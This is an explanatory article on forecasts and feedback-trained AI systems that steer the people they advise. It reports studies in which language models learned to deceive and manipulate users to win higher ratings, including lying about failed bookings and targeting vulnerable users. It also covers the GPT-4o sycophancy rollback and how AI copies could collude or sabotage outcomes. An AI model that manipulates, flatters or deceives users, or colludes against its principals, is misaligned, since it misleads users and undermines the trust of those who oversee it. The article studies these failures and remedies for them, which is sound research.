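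Competition limits how much influence any one firm has. Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. If one firm had answered 30% to favor its own bet, readers could have discovered the discrepancy cheaply. They would have had no reason to suspect a distortion of two or three points, but one that small could still make money for a firm with a large enough bet. The forecasts are also not fully independent, because firms usually build their forecasters on the same few commercial models and may share those models' errors.

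## Steering learned from readers' feedback

FutureSearch and Preseen know which bets they hold, but a system with no bets and no instruction to influence anyone can still learn to steer its readers if its developer trains it on their reactions. The system's outputs change its readers, the changed readers give different feedback, and training strengthens whatever behavior preceded good feedback.

Suppose a program writes a weekly market commentary that readers can mark with a thumbs-up. Calm commentary gets a thumbs-up from 50% of readers, whatever their mood. Alarming commentary gets one from 45% at first, but after a week it makes readers nervous, and 60% of nervous readers approve of it. Its average over four weeks is therefore about 56%. A program that learned from monthly ratings would learn to write alarming commentary, even though readers initially preferred calm commentary.

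### Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting system that learns only to reduce its prediction errors. Like a forecaster paid according to the Brier score, it gains when events become easier to predict. In a passage quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the main character thinks of Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, because that would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Elsewhere in the story, part of the system has begun to think strategically. Training preserves this part because its useful forecasts outweigh the errors it introduces for its own purposes.

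Planning of that kind is only one possible cause of steering. In the commentary example, a program that plans would post alarming commentary because it predicts that alarm makes readers nervous.

Selection among models, where a developer keeps whichever version scores best, does not require such a prediction. If twenty versions of the program each had their own readers for a month, an alarming one would probably score best.

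Accidental reinforcement can happen with less than a month of ratings. A program that uses only the latest week's ratings would normally keep posting calm commentary, since 50% is better than 45%. But if it happens to post alarming commentary two weeks in a row, the second week scores 60%, which favors continuing with alarming commentary.

Demski made a similar point in the discussion under John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). He imagined a person who often does what the system predicts. The predictions make the person's habits more regular, the system settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the habits become more regular still. This happens without either the person or the system planning it. Looking for a plan in a model's written reasoning would therefore miss two of the three causes.

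### Hidden incentives in simple programs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests for this behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn to act on it.

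In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each in any single round is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to that round's average error but removes 1 from the next round's.

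Programs trained in the ordinary way did not make the false prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the programs often made the false prediction, although the error formula had not changed.

In the other test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the program's score in the current round but takes a full point off its score in the next. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, sometimes even when selection took place after every round and so could not reward giving up points now to gain more later.

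Krueger and colleagues suspected that the programs were picking up a correlation. They tested this with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, without any selection among copies. The program still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of the rounds in which it cooperated came right after other rounds of cooperation, when rewards were higher. This inflated its estimate of the reward for cooperating and accidentally reinforced cooperation, even though the program was far too simple to plan.

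The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Ordinary training changed their interests too, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. The result shows only that the selection in population-based training can increase the change, and it did so only once accuracy was above 60%.

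### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tested.

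| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why the rating improved |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | The user already wanted approval |
| Political questions | Agree with extreme views | The user already held them |
| Booking help | Pretend that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of it | The user believed the booking had worked, or had doubts about the trip |
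| Action advice | Leave out the risks of, say, starting to smoke | The user did it, enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |

Only the action-advice set-up clearly contains all three steps of the mechanism. The user begins undecided, the model's half-truths change what the user does, and the result changes later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, because every user who took the harmful action had a good experience.

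The therapy-chat experiments also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have found few problems. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

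Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did not reduce the harm much. When another model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started discouraging users from travelling.

The model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether the model was planning. It looks like planning, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

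*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much worse a model treated those users than the others, to distinguish targeting from general bad behaviour.

Larger models targeted users less in therapy conversations (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). The therapy prompts stated that some users were vulnerable, and larger safety-trained models responded more cautiously. In action advice, a model had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted approval, and larger models seem to have been better at this. Models that behaved identically before training often diverged during it, so a model's good behavior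 in a test before training was weak evidence that it would behave well afterward. The results may not carry over to today's much larger models or to real users.

### Ratings from real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the first two steps on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers gave some of them a sycophantic version that readily took the user's side. Those participants came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than participants who used the non-sycophantic version. They also rated their chatbot's replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

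The chatbot changed its users and received better ratings. But the change may not have caused the ratings, since people could enjoy being agreed with. The experiment also did not use the ratings to train the chatbot.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-ups more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them. A thumbs-up given during the conversation cannot reflect such regret, so training on it would still reward the advice. The data are observational,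 however, and people who seek that kind of advice may also give thumbs-ups more readily.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

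OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which likely amplified the problem. It also mentions changes to how the model used memory and recent data, but gives no figures for the effect of any single change.

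OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training, because they relied on users' approval, which cannot expose flattery as a problem if users like it. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went ahead because of the users' response.

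This is good evidence that ratings from real users can contribute to a worse model, but not that GPT-4o exploited its effect on them. The ratings used in training came from before the release, so the update's effects on users cannot have influenced those ratings. Earlier versions of ChatGPT might have made people fonder of agreement, but OpenAI offers no evidence of that. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

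### Flattery or exploitation

A sceptic could therefore say that these systems only flatter people, or overfit to careless ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this view with a mathematical analysis that traces sycophancy to the preferences people express, not to a fault in how the reward model learns from them.

A system can also do a lot of harm by matching people's tastes without changing them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over 20 simulated people, whose personalities never changed. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, so competing for approval did not always make the posts less truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

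Better raters could reduce flattery, but a system would still have an incentive to influence readers if its training counted how those readers later behaved. A researcher could distinguish influence from flattery by checking whether the system accepts worse ratings now for better ones later. In the commentary example, a program that only matched its readers' tastes would never accept 45% approval when it could get 50%. Krueger and colleagues' number-prediction test offers the same kind of trade-off, and the programs that failed it accepted a guaranteed error in one round to make the next round easier.

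Accidental reinforcement can produce steering without such a sacrifice, so it needs a different test. A researcher could train one copy of the commentary program on ratings from its regular readers and another on ratings from new readers each week. New readers never rate alarming commentary above 45%, so the second copy should stay calm. If only the first copy became alarming, its effect on its regular readers would be the cause. The same comparison would work for the action-advice setting, where one version would keep the original users and the other would make users' later mood independent of whether they took the advice.

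The researcher would also need to follow individual readers, because average ratings can rise when dissatisfied people leave. The make-up of an audience can also affect a model's answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained paired copies of three language models on simulated feedback, one copy from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The copies then gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller experiment, giving both copies feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. A model trained on feedback from a partisan audience could drift towards one party's views and attract more of that party's supporters without changing any reader's mind.

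Ordinary benchmarks cannot test for exploitation, because they give every model the same fixed questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a deployed model influences what its users ask next, both later in a conversation and in new ones. Such a test has to let the model's answers affect the readers who will rate the model.

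## Forecasts given to someone who will act on them

A chatbot can raise its ratings by changing its users, but an adviser often has a more direct influence on the outcome. A government, hospital or company asks for a forecast to help it decide what to do, and its decision changes what happens.

### One forecast for each action

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which no single forecast is correct, as with the traffic jam on the mountain road. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of becoming serious if officials do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene, and they intervene only when the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% makes them intervene, which lowers the chance to 25%. If the forecast is 25%, they do nothing and the chance is 80%.

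The adviser can avoid this with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate forecast for each action the principal might take. "80% if you do nothing, 25% if you intervene" is correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which Covid-19 cases are certain to be high without social distancing and low with it. A conditional forecast that states both facts is correct and leads the officials to the right policy. Climate scientists already publish such forecasts when they project temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

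The remedy requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if one knows only which things influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. An epidemic forecast can easily violate it. If the public reads the forecast and stays at home before officials decide anything, the forecast also affects the number of cases through the public's behaviour, and "80% if you do nothing" may no longer hold. The adviser could make the forecast conditional on the public's behaviour too, but would then have to forecast many more combinations.

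A hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome also violates the condition. Suppose officials have hospital data that the adviser lacks, and intervene more readily when the data look bad. An alarming forecast would lead them to intervene in milder outbreaks too, so the typical number of cases after an intervention would depend on the forecast.

The actions must also be specific enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster could still influence which dish the diner orders. If it predicts that the diner will not enjoy the meal, the diner might order something cheap.

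### Why the expert may still mislead

Suppose a company can launch a product in one of two ways. An expert forecasts each launch's chance of success, and the company will choose the one with the higher forecast. It pays the expert by the Brier score, but it can score only the forecast for the launch it tries.

| Launch | True chance of success | Expert's expected score if honest about it |
|---|---|---|
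| A | 60% | −0.24 |
| B | 10% | −0.09 |

An honest expert leads the company to choose A and expects a score of −0.24. An expert who claims that A has only a 5% chance of success leads the company to choose B and expects a better score, −0.09, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The company's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%.

This expert would have a perfect record, unlike a forecaster who exaggerates a single forecast. The false number was for A, which the company never tried, and launches that the expert gave a 10% chance would succeed 10% of the time.

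The conflict arises whenever a worse action is easier to predict. If the best action has a 60% chance of success, this is true of any alternative with a chance below 40%. If even the best action will probably fail, it is true of every worse action. An expert advising on experimental treatments with success rates of 40%, 20% and 5% would score best by steering the patient to the treatment with the 5% rate, because its failure is the easiest to predict.

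Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, so the unit withholds extra care and the risk stays at 90%. Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, does not by itself solve the problem. The best-scoring pair gives the true 90% risk without extra care and a false, even higher risk with it.

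Experts in a market can have a different reason to mislead. In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the organiser cancels the bets on actions that nobody takes. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the trader did not improve the wind forecast. If the trader also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point.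 The trader is steering the company towards an action on which the market was wrong, rather than a predictable one.

### Two impossibility results

Scoring accuracy with a different formula would not solve the problem. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can reliably get honest forecasts from a single expert if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change the score. Decision-makers like these rules because they do not have to state how much they value each outcome.

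When there are two possible outcomes, an honest forecast of 10% has the same expected score under a symmetric rule as an honest forecast of 90%. If the rule is also strictly proper, the curve of expected scores for honest forecasts bends upwards, so its lowest point is at 50%. Under any such rule, an expert therefore expects a higher score when the chance is 10% than when it is 60%.

Boeken and colleagues proved a more general result by allowing the principal to react to the forecast in any way. An ordinary scoring rule can then favor an incorrect forecast, even for the action the principal takes. In Boeken's example, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The principal takes the first if the forecasts are very close to correct, and otherwise takes the second. An honest expert expects a score of −0.25. An expert who reports 40% for both gets the principal to take the second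 action and expects −0.21, although 40% is 15 percentage points too high for that action.

Real principals are unlikely to react like this, because they do not know which forecast is correct. The theorem shows that no ordinary rule works for every possible principal, but not how badly a rule would do with a typical one. Othman and Sandholm's result is more worrying in practice, because most people want to use a forecast to choose the action that looks best.

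*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several known repairs and treats them as interchangeable modules. They may be interchangeable in a proof, but they require very different things from the principal.

### Taking every action some of the time

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, the principal chooses an action partly at random. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the principal divides the expert's score by the chosen action's probability.

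Suppose the company chooses the launch that looks better 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It scores only the forecast for the launch it chooses, multiplying the score by 10/9 for the favourite and by 10 for the other. The expert's expected score is then the same as if the company tried both launches and scored both forecasts. An honest expert expects −0.24 − 0.09 = −0.33, and changing which launch the company favours does not alter that total. Claiming that A has a 5% chance lowers the expected score to −0.63.

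Chen and colleagues also proved that the principal must leave some chance of taking every action if honesty is to be strictly better for the expert. If the principal will never take a particular action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for the same report, so no formula can make honesty strictly better for both.

In the launch example, the randomness lowers the company's chance of success from 60% to 55%. Taking its second choice only 1% of the time would raise the chance to 59.5%, but the company would then have to multiply the score for that launch by 100. The expert's average pay would stay the same, but a single unlucky result could cost the expert a hundred times the usual penalty. The proof assumes that experts care only about their average pay, but few consultants would sign such a contract. Chen and colleagues showed that in a market, the organiser's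 worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

An AI system in training would not object to the contract, but Hudson points out that an action with a tiny probability needs an enormous amount of training data before its score has any effect. The principal must also know the exact probabilities and keep the promise to follow them. The intensive care unit would have to withhold care from some patients at random, raising their risk of death from 20% to 90%. If the doctors overruled the draw whenever it denied a patient care, the experts would soon learn that they could safely mislead the doctors.

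### Paying the expert a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal always follows the expert's recommendation. The expert receives a share in the principal's project, so the expert wants the project to succeed.

A fixed share gives the expert a reason to recommend A but no reason to forecast its chance accurately. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore offer shares at rising prices. As in a betting market, the price at which the expert stops buying reveals the expected value of the project. One such scheme pays

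payment = m × y − m²/2

where m is the value the expert reports and y is the value the principal obtains, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. An expert who recommends A and honestly reports 0.6 expects 0.18. Reporting 0.9 for A lowers this to 0.135, and honestly recommending B brings only 0.005. The scheme escapes Othman and Sandholm's result because it is not symmetric: it pays more for success than for failure.

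The expert has a strict incentive to be honest only about the recommendation and its expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, without further assumptions, no scheme of this kind can also reward honesty about the rest of the forecast. For example, an expert could describe an even chance of $2 million or nothing as a certain $1 million without losing any pay. A risk-averse principal would have to include that aversion in the definition of value beforehand.

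A principal who consults several experts generally cannot let any of them profit from failure, so she cannot use an adviser who has shorted the company's shares. She also cannot pay experts according to how much they change her mind, as a prediction market does. Under a scheme that strictly rewards honesty, even an expert with no useful information expects to earn something.

Boeken and colleagues add an accuracy bonus to the share. It rewards honesty about the whole forecast for the chosen action, but only if the bonus is small enough. Suppose a bold marketing campaign will earn either $2 million or nothing, with equal chances, and a cautious one is certain to earn $900,000. An adviser with a 1% share expects $10,000 from the bold campaign and $9,000 from the cautious one. Now add a bonus of up to $20,000 based on the Brier score. An honest adviser expects three quarters of it for an even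 chance and all of it for a certainty:

| Maximum accuracy bonus | Adviser's expected pay, bold campaign | Adviser's expected pay, cautious campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| $900 | $10,675 | $9,900 |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | $29,000 |

The large bonus makes the adviser prefer the cautious campaign, although it earns the company less. A bonus smaller than the $1,000 gap between the two shares can never do this. To set a safe bonus, the principal must know in advance that the actions differ by at least some amount, but need not know which is better. Boeken and colleagues think such knowledge is plausible for a bold campaign or a risky operation. If the gap might be only $10, the bonus must be below $10 and would hardly repay the work of forecasting. The adviser still has no strict reason to be honest about the campaign that the company rejects.

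All these schemes require the principal to put a number on every outcome, which is easy for a company that cares only about profit but hard for a hospital that must weigh survival against disability. Hudson adds that giving the adviser a share of the outcome's value may fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or can report. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings have learned to raise those ratings by misleading the users, and an adviser rewarded according to the principal's later satisfaction could do the same.

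An expert, such as a supplier who will win an order if the company expands, may also have a private interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes compensating such experts for what they lose when the decision maker chooses an action they like less. Once compensation has made the supplier indifferent to the decision, a proper scoring rule can reward an honest forecast. But the decision maker needs to know how much the supplier stands to gain, and the model covers only forecasts of things the decision does not affect, such as next year's demand.

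### Scoring experts against each other

Hudson's method keeps the symmetric score and lets the principal always take the best-looking action. The principal hires at least two experts and pays each one their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

An honest expert prefers B in the launch example because the part of the Brier penalty due to uncertainty, q(1 − q), is smaller for B. With two experts who forecast p₁ and p₂ for the chosen launch, the first expects

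(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The penalty for uncertainty is the same for both experts, so it cancels when their scores are compared. Steering the company to B improves both scores by 0.15 and gives neither expert an advantage, and making the outcome harder to predict also affects both equally. An expert gains only by giving a forecast closer to the truth than the rival's.

Removing the reason to lie is not enough, because two experts who both claimed that A has a 5% chance would still each score zero. Hudson therefore has the principal, here the company, believe the more favourable forecast for each action. If one expert tells the truth about A, the company chooses A, and the honest expert gains 0.30 from the liar. An expert who overstates B's chance as 90% gets the company to choose B, but loses 0.64 to a rival who honestly said 10%. Hudson proved that whenever no expert can do better by changing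 only their own report, the principal takes the best action and every expert has forecast that action honestly.

Hudson also proved that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve the result. A developer is therefore unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

A principal might hesitate to ignore the less favourable forecast. If there are two experts, she can average their forecasts instead, provided her preferences meet a mild consistency condition, but averaging can fail with more than two. Suppose options A and B have a 60% and a 30% chance of success, and nine of ten experts say that A is hopeless while forecasting B correctly. The tenth can raise A's average to at most 10%, which is too low for the principal to choose A, so the tenth gets no reward for telling the truth. One solution in Hudson (2024), an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to leave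 each expert out of the average with a small probability.

Zero-sum scoring still gives the experts only a weak reason to be honest about actions the principal does not take. If she wants accurate forecasts for some of those, she can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, so she never has to risk a disastrous one, as she would in Chen and colleagues' scheme. If the list of actions is long, she can repeatedly ask the experts to compare two halves of it. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

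Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated principal usually chose the actions with better forecasts. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on that choice so that the networks could learn to steer it. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about the action the principal took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results both kept improving.

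Hudson's second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results show that the incentive works on the simple learners it was designed for. The experiments did not involve language models, human decision-makers or experts with interests outside the contest.

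### Collusion

Two experts who care only about their scores cannot both gain by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. In larger groups, cooperation can even help the principal. Hudson's earlier version shows that averaging works for any number of experts if they can form coalitions, because the others can jointly expose a liar and share the resulting gain in score.

The protection disappears if the same company owns both experts. Suppose the owner has shorted the shares of the firm that is launching the product. Both experts say that A has a 5% chance, the firm chooses B, and the owner profits when the launch fails. The owner's total score is zero whatever the experts say, so it loses nothing on the scores when they lie. Neither expert has a reason to switch to an honest forecast, because the 0.30 it would win would come from the same owner. Independent experts could reach a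 similar arrangement if an outsider paid each of them more than 0.30 to give the same false forecast.

Copies of one AI model may not need an agreement. If two copies always give identical forecasts, each scores zero, whether the forecasts are true or false. In Hudson's experiments, the training calculation treated the other forecast as fixed, so each forecast improved as if it faced an independent rival. A more capable model might take into account that its copy will reason the same way, and would then have no reason to be honest.

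### Unequal knowledge

Hudson's proofs assume that every expert knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that only one of two experts knows them, and the company averages their forecasts. The other expert knows nothing and says 50% for both launches.

| Informed expert's report | Average for A | Average for B | Company chooses | Informed expert's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | 55% | 30% | A | 0.01 |
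| A 5%, B 10% | 27.5% | 30% | B | 0.16 |

The gain from lying is 0.15, the same as a lone expert gained at the start, because the uninformed rival's score is the same for both launches and subtracting it doesn't change the gain. More generally, experts gain by steering the principal towards actions they understand better than their rivals do.

Two well-informed experts have less to gain this way, and may find it hard to guess where the other is weak. In Hudson's experiments, the slightly different forecasts did not lead to dishonesty, but they came from the same network and so drew on the same knowledge. Hudson regards the general case as unsolved. Copies of one model have more equal knowledge, but are also more likely to act together.

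A stronger version of the scheme can also fail because of small disagreements. Hudson proved that experts would be strictly honest about every action if the principal always took an action they disagreed about, and chose the best one only when they agreed completely. But experts with even slightly different estimates would disagree about every action, so the principal's choice would have nothing to do with what she wants.

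### Experts who can act for themselves

In all these schemes except Boutilier's, the expert affects the outcome only by influencing the principal. An expert who can also delay a delivery, write to customers or trade in the market has other ways to gain.

Suppose the company chooses launch A after one expert has forecast a 60% chance of success and the other 55%. The first expert outscores the second by 0.0425 if the launch succeeds, and the second outscores the first by 0.0575 if it fails. The second expert is therefore 0.10 better off if the launch fails, and would gain by sabotaging it. This gain is always twice the difference between the forecasts, so it is zero when the experts agree.

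Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares avoid this problem, since every expert who holds one wants the project to succeed. A principal who uses zero-sum scoring could add a bonus for success, as Shi and colleagues proposed for employees who might sabotage a product. In this case any bonus above 0.10 would be enough. But the principal would then have to say which outcomes are good and how much they are worth, and the main advantage of a symmetric score was that it didn't require this.

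## Ways to score a forecast without rewarding its influence

A conditional forecast needs a list of possible actions, and often nobody can write one. For example, when a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, each of its thousands of readers may react differently. Other designs keep the single forecast and change how it is scored. Researchers have tried two of them, the counterfactual oracle and training towards stability, on small neural networks.

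### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle.

1. The oracle makes its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. Usually the principal reads the forecast, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next.
3. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

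Honesty earns the oracle the best expected score when its forecast is hidden, because a hidden forecast cannot change the outcome. The oracle gains nothing from any effect a published forecast has on the outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

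The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. Publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

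A warning should often predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. If an outbreak would have an 80% chance of becoming serious without a forecast to alert officials, they need to hear that figure, even if acting on it lowers the risk. An investor who wants next month's share price needs a forecast that accounts for its own effect, because other investors will read it too.

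The design also needs many forecasts. If the system hides 1% of them, it takes 10,000 forecasts to get 100 scored outcomes, which is 27 years for a forecaster that publishes daily. Hiding half would speed up the learning, but the principal would then see only half the forecasts. The principal can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then learn to predict a world in which people read the second. Someone must also produce the outcome when the answer is hidden. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works learns nothing unless doctors test the treatment without seeing its answer.

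Readers may also react to a missing forecast. If they expect one every Monday and sell when none appears, the oracle will learn how prices behave after a missing forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this problem and loses no forecasts, because it hides forecasts only inside the model that the system uses for planning. The answer's accuracy then depends on how well that model represents a world that the system may never observe.

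### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

A forecaster can learn from published forecasts without learning to influence outcomes if its training treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast. In the share example, publishing a forecast p makes the chance of a fall 0.3 + 0.5p, so a forecast of 70% makes the chance 65%. If the training calculation holds that 65% fixed, lowering the forecast by one percentage point improves the expected Brier score by about 0.001. If the calculation uses the same data and scoring formula but includes the forecast's effect on the chance, raising the forecast by one point improves the score by 0.001.

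*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that if the audience reacts weakly enough, training that ignores the forecast's effect settles at a nearby fixed point, here 60%. A strong or sudden reaction can keep it from settling, as with ordinary retraining.

When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the learner reaches. In the newspaper's bank-run example, a learner that starts at 59% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends at 90%. The learner has no goal that drives this outcome, but its owner may have one. An owner who has shorted the bank's shares could set the starting forecast at 61% and truthfully say that every later update only corrected an error.

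The developer also has to keep the forecast's effect out of the rest of the process, including any search for the best training settings. Hudson's experiments provide some evidence that the remedy works. In small networks that had already learned to steer, removing the forecast's effect from the training calculation reduced the steering about as well as zero-sum scoring between two identical forecasts. Only zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts worked faster.

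### A flat fee and an audit

Chan proposes auditing the forecaster instead of scoring the forecast against the outcome. If a financial institution misreports an important figure, for example, investigators may be able to subpoena documents that show what it knew. In Chan's model, the chance of failing an audit grows with the distance between the published forecast and the true probability, and a forecaster who fails pays a fine.

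Adding such a fine to a proper scoring rule reduces the distortion but does not remove it. For small exaggerations, the chance of failing the audit grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to it. The forecaster therefore always gains from some exaggeration, however large the fine. Chan proposes dropping the score and paying a flat fee, so that the forecaster can affect only the expected fine.

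The share example fits Chan's model if the chance of a fall is 60% without a forecast and publishing a forecast moves that chance halfway towards the forecast value. The table shows the forecaster's best report when the chance of failing an audit equals the squared error.

| Fine, in units of the Brier score | Best report with Brier score and audit | Best report with flat fee and audit |
|---|---|---|
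| 0 | 100% | All reports pay the same |
| 1 | 65% | 60% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 60% |

The weak point is the auditor, who must recognise the true probability. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. In training, a developer could subtract the fine from the reward, so finding out the model's internal forecast is probably harder than imposing the fine.

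The audit can also enforce a forecast that becomes wrong once it is published. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it states the probability that would hold without the forecast's influence. This probability is also the fixed point in the share example, but not in Chan's model of a self-defeating forecast. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and a confident forecast keeps supporters at home, publishing the honest forecast of 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. Chan supports the proposal with proofs and numerical plots, not trained models.

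### Scoring the gap between forecast and result

The Brier penalty has one part for being wrong and another for the event's uncertainty, and a forecaster steers in order to reduce the second. Boeken and colleagues propose charging only for the first. The principal does not know the true probability, so she estimates it from several events that share the same forecast. If n events share the forecast p, and a fraction m of them happen, she charges

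(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

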